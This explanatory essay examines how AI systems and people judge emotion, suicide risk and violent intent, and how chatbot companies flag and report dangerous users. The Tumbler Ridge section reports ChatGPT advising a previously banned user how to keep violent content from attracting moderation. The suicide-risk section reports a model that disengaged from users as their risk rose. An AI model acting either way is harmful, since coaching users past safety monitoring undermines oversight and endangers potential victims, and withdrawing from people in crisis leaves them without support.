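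In a typical item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief, because the answer key follows a theory that links each emotion to a way of judging events, and relief fits the end of something unpleasant. In other items, the test-taker chooses what someone should do. In an example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the praise. The accepted answer is that Michael should talk to his superior, rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back.

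Experts set the answer key for one of the five tests, and most of the other keys came from theories of emotion or conflict. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with experts and theories about what people typically feel and what usually helps. It doesn't show what a real person in Michael's position should do if his superior is the colleague's best friend.

| Test | What it asks | Six models | People in earlier studies | People in the 2025 study |
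|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The best action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| STEU | What someone most likely feels | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| GECo Regulation | What you would think in a bad moment at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | What you would do about another person's emotion | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The 25-point gap overstates the models' lead. Many of the people in the earlier studies were students. In another part of their research, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62% on the same tests, with the first two shortened.

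The two GECo tests also ask people what they would think or do, not what would be best. Someone who knows that she should stay calm but admits that she would blame her boss loses points. But the models had instructions to choose the correct option. On the regulation test, people pick two of four thoughts and earn half a point for each good one, so guessing yields 50% on average, and people scored barely higher. On the other three tests, the models still led clearly, averaging 80% against 67% for the newer participants.

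Memorization may explain some of that lead, because the items of those three tests are available online and the models may have been trained on them. But the models scored highest on the regulation test, whose items are protected by copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and people rated only 12% of the new scenarios as very similar to an old one. The new versions were about as hard for people as the originals overall, though people scored 93% on one of them, compared with 69% on its original.

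A more serious limit is that the test items describe the signs of emotion, so the test-taker doesn't have to notice them. One item describes a woman at a concert whose heart beats faster and who closes her eyes and wishes the moment could last forever. In a real conversation, someone has to pick up such signs and decide whether "great, just what I needed" is sincere or sarcastic. The multiple-choice format also makes the tests easier, because it lists the possible answers. A reviewer who reads "it ends tonight" has no list to remind them that it might be a threat to a partner. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that natural conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete. They add that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so some of the accepted answers may be wrong elsewhere.

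### What a face reveals

Many commercial systems look for emotions in faces instead of words. They assume that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness, and so on. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption. It holds only if people usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl when they are not (specificity), across situations and cultures.

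People make the facial expression expected for an emotion more often than chance, but not often enough to be reliable. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes on average. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. An article that Pocket republished puts the figure at about 35%, counting partial scowls.

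Most studies did not report how often people made these faces without feeling the emotion, but there are examples. Psychologists have long treated a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 33 of 174 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own ratings of their happiness did.

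The two weaknesses make each other worse. Suppose an office worker is angry in 100 of 1,000 short video clips. She scowls in 25% of the angry clips and, while concentrating, in 5% of the other 900. Software that treats every scowl as anger would label 70 clips as angry. It would be wrong about 45 of them, nearly two-thirds, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry clips.

People are not good at this either. Participants in experiments tend to agree about what a face shows when they choose from a short list of emotion words, but they agree much less when they can use their own words. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* describes an experiment with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of the 13 emotions studied, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Participants judged the photographs differently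 when they could also read the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

Some psychologists still defend the older view. *When You're Smiling* describes their position that each emotion has a core expression, and that people depart from it because they hide their feelings or follow their culture's customs. Barrett and colleagues reply that faces vary too much for this to be the whole explanation. The dispute matters much less for a decision about a particular person than for the theory of emotion. Under either theory, a system that infers feelings from faces will misread a worker who smiles at her manager because her job requires it.

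Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article which claimed that software had reached human accuracy at recognising emotions in video, audio and text. Such claims need care because researchers have no independent measure of what someone feels. They rely on the person's own account, on observers, or on their own assumptions about what a situation should provoke. Barrett and colleagues therefore object to calling agreement between people "accuracy". Software that matches observers' labels has learned to reproduce their judgements, including their mistakes.

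### Europe's ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble gives reasons much like those of Barrett and colleagues, including limited reliability and a lack of specificity. It also mentions the imbalance of power between those who run such systems and the workers or students they watch.

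The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under European Commission guidelines, software that analyses only the content of a text falls outside the ban. So a call centre may not use a system that detects anger in its workers' voices, but the ban does not prevent it from using a language model to look for discontent in their emails, although data protection law might. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so a haulage company can still use a camera that detects sleepy drivers.

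This boundary makes sense if the main worry is unreliable software, because a text usually carries more context than a face, but less sense if the worry is the power the software gives those who use it. An employee may have more to fear from a system that correctly infers from her emails that she wants to leave than from one that misreads her scowl. More reliable software would therefore weaken only one of the two reasons for the ban.

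### Suicide risk in what people write

Researchers have tested language models on suicide risk with material much closer to practice than exam questions. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. They turned the answers into short descriptions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet assess the risk in each. They scored the models against each person's own rating of the risk they had been in.

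Few studies have a more direct measure of what a person felt, although the participants were looking back and the researchers excluded anyone currently in crisis. The models identified the type of risk with high accuracy, and their assessments of its severity largely matched the participants' own. They performed worse on suicidality than on the other two types of risk.

These descriptions state the facts, but people in conversation often only hint at them. Vowels and colleagues report that in their earlier study, the therapy chatbot Amanda identified risk in only a minority of the cases that a human coder had marked. When one participant talked about severe anxiety, the chatbot asked no follow-up questions.

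In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) used complete transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four of its counsellors independently rated 100 cases for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt. The researchers compared the ratings of an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, with the counsellors' majority view. They point out that the scale measures which risk factors are present, not how likely a person is to attempt suicide. Even perfect agreement would therefore show only that the model interprets a conversation as the counsellors do.

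They also cite an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with clinicians at predicting suicide plans. GPT-4 found 62% of the people with a plan, and 60% of its warnings were right. The clinicians found 53%, and 70% of their warnings were right. In a group that includes 100 people with a plan, GPT-4 would find 62 and raise about 41 false alarms, while the clinicians would find 53 and raise about 23. That is about two more false alarms for each additional person found. A service would probably accept that if it responds with a gentle question, but it might not if it sends the police.

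Clear cases are also easier for models when the task is judging suicide risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that models could usefully sort call transcripts into two levels of risk, but had more difficulty recognising milder suicidal thoughts than high risk. Translating the calls into English first also gave useful results, so a model may not need to work in the caller's language. A translation may still lose a local way of hinting at death.

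Researchers can get more certain answers to test against by using imaginary people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes one such test, VERA-MH, for which clinicians wrote ten profiles of imaginary users, each with a fixed level of suicide risk and a tendency to speak openly or vaguely. Software plays the user in conversation with a chatbot, and clinicians and a language model then rate the chatbot's responses. The researchers know what each imaginary user intends because they decided it in advance, but a real person in crisis may be undecided.

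### Predicting what someone will do

Someone who understands a message may still not know what its sender will do, and such predictions have a poor record even without AI. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. Risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and prediction did not improve over that period. However, the studies lasted nearly ten years on average and rarely combined several factors, so they are weak evidence about how well a clinician can predict what a patient will do tonight by asking them.

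*Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment* covers a shorter period. According to HCPLive, it followed 1,818 patients who came to Massachusetts General Hospital's emergency department between 2015 and 2017. About 13% of those with one-month data attempted suicide within that month, and about 22% of those with six-month data did so within six months.

The researchers scored predictions by AUC. MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* explains this as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who attempts suicide had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 50%.

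| Basis of the prediction | Within one month | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 67% | 60% |
| Health records | 71% | 65% |
| Patient's own answers to questions | 76% | 77% |
| Best combination | 77% | 79% |

The clinicians had assessed these patients in person, but this gave them no advantage over a questionnaire. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment* reports that adding records or the clinicians' views to the patients' answers improved the result by only one or two points. Some of the questionnaire's success probably came from the statistical model that weighed the answers, as Meehl would have expected.

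The scores may be unfair to clinicians. If a doctor admits the patients who worry her most and this prevents some of them from attempting suicide, her correct warnings about those patients count as mistakes. The questionnaire has this problem to a lesser degree, because the doctors acted on their own judgement, not its score.

Clinicians' performance also depends on where they work. In a separate study of attempts within 90 days, MGH Psychiatry News reports scores of 77% for outpatient clinicians, 64% for clinicians on hospital wards and 60% in emergency departments. Outpatient clinicians may do better because they often know their patients, while emergency doctors usually don't. Outpatients are probably also easier to rank because their risk varies more, whereas almost everyone on a psychiatric ward is already at high risk.

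### Access or perception

People find it hard to tell what a stranger is thinking or feeling. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then had each watch the recording and write down what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments. Each then guessed what the other had written. By Ickes's estimate, strangers are right about 20% of the time, and close friends and married couples about 35%. People are also poor at detecting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

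These results suggest that a human reviewer's main advantage is access to more information about the claimant, rather than better perception. The reviewer can ask a direct question, phone again the next day, talk to the claimant's sister, or remember that the claimant always sounds desperate at the end of the month.

One direct question can greatly reduce uncertainty about what a person intends. Suppose that 1,000 people send messages like "it ends tonight", and 50 of them intend to kill themselves that night. If, when asked directly, 35 of the 50 admit it and 19 of the other 950 also say yes, then 65% of those who say yes are in immediate danger, compared with 5% of the whole group. Among those who say no, the figure is 1.6%. But that 1.6% is 15 people who concealed their plans, and research on lying gives little reason to think that a stranger would notice.

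The questioner in this calculation doesn't have to be human. The result depends on how many of the 50 tell the truth, and people may be more candid with a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did.

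A machine also has to ask questions when it has the chance. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied OLMo-2-32b, an open model, with 43 volunteer therapists and trainees. As users showed more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Judd thinks other models may do the same, but tested only this one. Developers can try to correct this behavior in training, but they can't supply facts that nobody has told the model.

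Developers could give machines much of the other access that a reviewer has. A chatbot can store earlier conversations and compare tonight's message with them. A hospital can let a system read its files. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) mentions growing evidence that clinicians' notes contain information about American veterans' lives that the coded parts of the veterans' records lack. A system could also send the sister a message.

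The obstacles are mostly permission and trust. The sender may not want the sister to know, and the sister may not answer a machine. People are used to a caseworker who remembers 60 claimants, but a system that remembers every conversation with millions of people looks like surveillance. If users think it may report them, some will stop telling it anything, and it will lose the information that made it useful. It also can't knock on a door, so somebody still has to visit in person when someone stops replying.

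Human reviewers often lack this access too. An employee who reads a transcript and isn't allowed to contact the sender has to rely on perception alone, where people are weakest. To benefit from human judgement in such cases, a company has to let its reviewers talk to the sender.

### Whether empathy requires feeling

Some scholars object that even a machine that asks good questions and predicts well lacks real empathy. The psychologist Anat Perry argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people value empathy partly because it takes effort and shows that the other person cares. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that better technology can't remove the basic obstacles to empathic AI in healthcare, because a machine has no feelings and so can't engage emotionally with a patient.

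The usual reply is that a decision needs only accuracy. Schlegel and colleagues think many uses of AI need only cognitive empathy, which is correct reasoning about emotions, and not affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. In *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), Michael Inzlicht and colleagues go further and argue that machines could improve people's lives by expressing empathy without some of the biases of human empathy. Schlegel and colleagues also cite a study in which raters found ChatGPT's answers on a medical forum more empathic than physicians'.

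Perry's argument is mainly about comfort, and the reply does not weaken it. A parent who has just lost a child may want company from a person who also knows grief, however well a machine chooses its words. But wanting that company is not a reason to have a person decide whether the parent qualifies for a benefit.

Halpern poses a more direct challenge, because she has long argued that feeling improves accuracy. She says a doctor who is moved by a patient pays attention to the right things, and the patient tells her more. If so, emotionally engaged clinicians should make better predictions, which researchers could test. The emergency department figures don't support her, since a questionnaire did better than the doctors, but emergency doctors have little time to engage with patients. The better results of outpatient clinicians fit her view, although there are other explanations for them.

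Feeling can also reduce accuracy. The federal judges who favoured a sympathetic defendant seem to have responded to something irrelevant to the appeal. Schlegel and colleagues add that people sometimes misread others because the truth would be unwelcome. For example, a husband might prefer not to notice that his wife is unhappy.

An agency could have a system estimate how severe a claimant's hardship is, and have a caseworker explain the outcome to the claimant and listen to her. But if the caseworker can't change the decision, the claimant may find little comfort in being understood.

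## How chatbot companies judge users who may be dangerous

Chatbot companies have to judge people's intentions on a far larger scale than any benefits agency does. Software scans conversations, employees read some of those it flags, and a few people decide whether to call the police about someone they have never spoken to. In the best-documented case, the software flagged a user who later killed eight people, and the employees who discussed her messages disagreed about what to do.

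### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 a user described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Others questioned whether the case met the legal and internal standards for doing so, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The managers decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

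On 10 February 2026 the user killed two members of her family at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not gone to the police in June because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

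Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) describes both accounts, using three unnamed sources and material from the user's chat history. Soon after the ban, she used the new account to tell ChatGPT that she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario hadn't been real. ChatGPT explained why such content would attract attention and advised her how to avoid it. She kept discussing violence on the second account until the day of the attack. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

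### What went wrong

The software correctly picked out this account in June from among hundreds of millions. OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it failed to detect her. The ban did little to reduce the danger, because it closed an account the company was already watching and she continued on another that it wasn't monitoring.

It is harder to say whether anyone misread her intent. The employees who wanted to call the police may have seen a danger that their colleagues missed. Or everyone may have thought the danger about equally likely, but some thought a lower probability was enough to justify a call. A company could tell which disagreement it had by asking each reviewer how likely the user is to hurt someone, and how likely that would have to be to justify calling the police.

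The clearest evidence concerns the reporting threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its current criteria, so a different rule would have led to a different decision about the same messages. The word "imminent" was a poor fit for this case because the attack came almost eight months after the ban, and the people who saw nothing imminent in June were arguably right. How soon someone might act matters a great deal to an officer deciding whether to go to a house tonight, but a person can be dangerous before deciding when to act.

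The employees who wanted to call the police also lacked the authority to do so. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has since told a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport that experts in the legal team make these judgement calls. Lawyers can say what the company may disclose, but they have no special skill in telling a fantasy from a plan. If any two trained reviewers could have sent a case to the police, OpenAI would probably have reported this user, along with more people who meant no harm.

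All of this is easier to see now than it was in June 2025. Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that company leaders met that summer to examine about ten cases. The public knows what became of only one of those users. If one in ten people who write such messages goes on to attack someone, reporting all of them means nine unnecessary police visits for each attacker, which most people would accept. If one in ten thousand does, it means 9,999 unnecessary visits for each attacker. A fair test would mix the June messages with flagged conversations from users who harmed nobody, and ask specialists who don't know the outcomes which ones they would report. Outsiders can't run that test without the logs. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 and wants the company to release the logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux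 armes*.

A call to the police might not have prevented the attack, since they already had reasons to worry. Financial Express reports that police had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. But they apparently didn't know about the messages, and nothing suggests that OpenAI knew about the visits or the guns. Each had facts that would have made the other's information more alarming. This is the best argument for reporting some uncertain cases, because a call can be a way to learn more as well as an accusation, provided the police have time to investigate.

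### The new rules and the 200 referrals

OpenAI no longer expects a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it will contact the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, which would be before the attack. She did not say when the looser criteria took effect, or whether anyone applied them to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Reopening the cases staff had argued about would have taken little work if there were only about ten of them.

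OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process that begins when automated systems flag a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context and looks for patterns over time, then dismisses the case, acts against the account or refers the case for a fuller investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The rule still requires the risk to be imminent, although OpenAI now accepts weaker evidence of this. Two reviewers could still disagree about a user who seems serious but has mentioned no date.

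On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement doesn't give figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the total number of conversations from which the referrals came. Without an earlier figure for comparison, readers can't tell whether referrals rose or fell, or what the looser criteria have changed.

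OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. One, which Rijo describes, involved a Brazilian farmer who allegedly told ChatGPT over two months that he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so his referral isn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators couldn't see whether he had raised an idea himself or was responding to a suggestion from ChatGPT.

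OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering July to December 2026, but it has not committed to particular statistics. It does publish exact totals for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Referrals to the police are no harder to count, though child exploitation cases are often easier to judge because software can match a known illegal image without anyone having to work out what the sender intends.

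### One user in ten million

Dangerous users are hard to identify mostly because they are so rare. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million or more. Suppose a chatbot has somewhat more, 1.2 billion, and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning serious violence. If the software finds 90% of those people, it finds 108. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 12 million harmless people a week.

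The table shows what happens if the software becomes more precise and still finds 108 of the 120. Its figures are based on reviewers spending five minutes reading each conversation and working 40 hours a week.

| Harmless users flagged by mistake | Harmless people flagged each week | Reviewers needed | Harmless people flagged for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000,000 | 25,000 | 111,000 |
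| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 250 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 3 | 11 |

With a 1% false alarm rate, a reviewer who reads 480 conversations a week would see a real case about once every four and a half years. Wolfe's volunteers often missed targets that were far more common, so these reviewers would probably miss many of the 108 real cases. They would also read the private conversations of 12 million people who had done nothing wrong.

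In the middle row, the company needs a manageable staff but still makes many wrongful reports. If reviewers mistakenly report 1% of the 120,000 harmless people to the police, they make 1,200 wrongful reports a week, or about 11 for each real case, even if they never miss a real one. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about 15 a week, so its process must be far more selective than the one in this example. A more selective process usually also misses more of the dangerous users.

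Software that reached the bottom row would nearly solve the problem, but it is unlikely to find 90% of the real cases at that setting. Novelists, people who are furious with a former employer, and people frightened by their own thoughts can write messages that look like a plan. It would also be hard to prove that the software's false-alarm rate was that low, because by the 3/n rule the company would have to check about three million harmless users without finding one false alarm.

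Nobody knows what share of users are planning violence. If it is one in a million instead of one in ten million, there are 1,200 of them and every ratio in the last column is ten times better. Even then, a 1% false alarm rate would flag 11,000 harmless people for each real case.

These figures apply to software that scans every user, so they don't excuse the decision of June 2025. By the time a dozen employees are discussing one account, screening has ruled out almost all other users, so the chance that this user is dangerous is far higher than one in ten million.

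At that stage the decision depends mainly on how the company weighs failing to report an attacker against reporting a harmless user. Suppose it considers preventing one mass killing worth 1,000 wrongful police contacts, and thinks police would stop one in five of the attacks they hear about. It should then call the police whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%. Someone who has had bad experiences with the police would give wrongful contacts more weight and get a higher threshold. Any threshold implies some such weighting, but a company can avoid stating it by using a phrase like "credible and imminent".

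### When flagged conversations wait

A company that employs slightly too few reviewers soon has a long queue. Suppose the software flags 120,000 conversations a week and the staff can read 100,000. After half a year, 520,000 are waiting. If reviewers take them in order, a newly flagged conversation containing a message like "it ends tonight" will wait more than five weeks. Hiring enough people to read 120,000 a week would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it.

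Companies can first read the messages their software scores as most alarming, so explicit threats get attention quickly. Ambiguous messages are likely to get middling scores and wait the longest, although human readers are supposed to be most useful for these. A company can also shorten waiting times by making the software flag fewer people, but then nobody reads the conversations it no longer flags.

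OpenAI's April description sets no deadline for reading a flagged conversation. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic's policies don't specify how quickly its staff act either, and describes two cases in which the company went to the police.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned his account. The report would have come too late if he had meant to act that weekend, but a spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

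About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them because of their severity, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

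Both users had named a target and mentioned a gun, so Anthropic seemed to have stronger evidence than a reviewer usually gets. Both then said they hadn't meant it, as people in their position would whether or not it was true. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that explicit wording is a poor guide to how serious someone is. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users, and that outsiders can't find out who decides or what happens to the conversations it doesn't report. He doesn't think the company should have stayed silent.

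### Telling a parent instead of the police

Companies handle the risk of suicide differently from threats to others. Under OpenAI's April rules, an adult who writes "it ends tonight" and seems to mean suicide gets crisis resources and encouragement to contact someone. If the same words seem to threaten a partner, the company may call the police. How the company interprets the message therefore determines whether it tells anyone, and whom.

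OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company has since let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. If its software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it might also involve the police in rare cases. In April it announced a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

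The alerts have done badly in an outside test. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tried more than 4,000 prompts on the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that no parent got a notification within an hour, even after explicit statements about a crisis. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* adds that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or never. Waiting for a reviewer may explain some of the delay, though the reports don't say so. If it does, human review slows alerts in cases where an hour can matter.

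These alerts are much more likely to be correct than reports of planned massacres, because distress is far more common. Suppose one in 1,000 of ten million teenage users is in acute danger in a given week. Software that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 11 teenagers by mistake for each one it flags correctly, compared with 111,000 people in the earlier example. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken report to the police. It can still do serious harm if the teenager is afraid of that parent, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged conversation may not know about that fear.

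In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This stops the chatbot from feeding the fixation. But it also removes a chance to ask what the user meant, and one direct question can reveal a lot about intent.

### The objection to lower thresholds

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. International Business Times describes conversations that OpenAI's contractors read to improve the model, including some in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. Those users apparently didn't realise that a person might see it. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reports that OpenAI unsettled users who had thought their conversations were private when it confirmed that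 staff may read flagged chats and pass urgent ones to the police.

With a lower threshold, a company reports more harmless people to the police, and it may not find more dangerous ones if users become less open. Suppose 100 users are planning violence and 50 of them mention it to a chatbot. A strict rule that reports 40% of those 50 identifies 20 people. A looser rule that reports 60% identifies 30 if users remain as open as before. If only 33 mention their plans, the looser rule also identifies about 20. No study cited here measures how much people hold back when they expect a company to report them.

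Referrals also bypass a safeguard. A government that wants to read someone's conversations normally has to make a formal request, which OpenAI can examine and refuse. OpenAI counted 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. It made more than 200 referrals in the following three months, so it now seems to contact the authorities on its own initiative more often than they formally request users' content.

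Lawsuits may push the threshold lower still. Mother Jones counts more than three dozen by Tumbler Ridge victims and their families, which accuse OpenAI of knowing that the user was planning an attack. OpenAI denies the allegations. Whatever the courts decide, a manager can see that failing to report one user did the company serious harm, while reporting a harmless user, who then gets a visit from the police, is unlikely to cause it much trouble. Judges who follow a bail algorithm to protect themselves have a similar incentive.

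The privacy objection is strongest against setting the software that scans everyone to flag more conversations, because each small change exposes thousands or millions more of them to strangers. It is weaker against reporting more of the few cases on which trained reviewers already disagree. A company could report more of those cases and add relatively few wrongful reports, particularly if a reviewer could talk to the user first or a mental health team could respond instead of armed police.

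The people it reports by mistake would still need a way to respond. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its April description doesn't mention any way to appeal a referral or any duty to tell the user about it. A successful appeal can restore an account, but the Brazilian farmer, if he is innocent, can't get back the 54 days he spent in custody.
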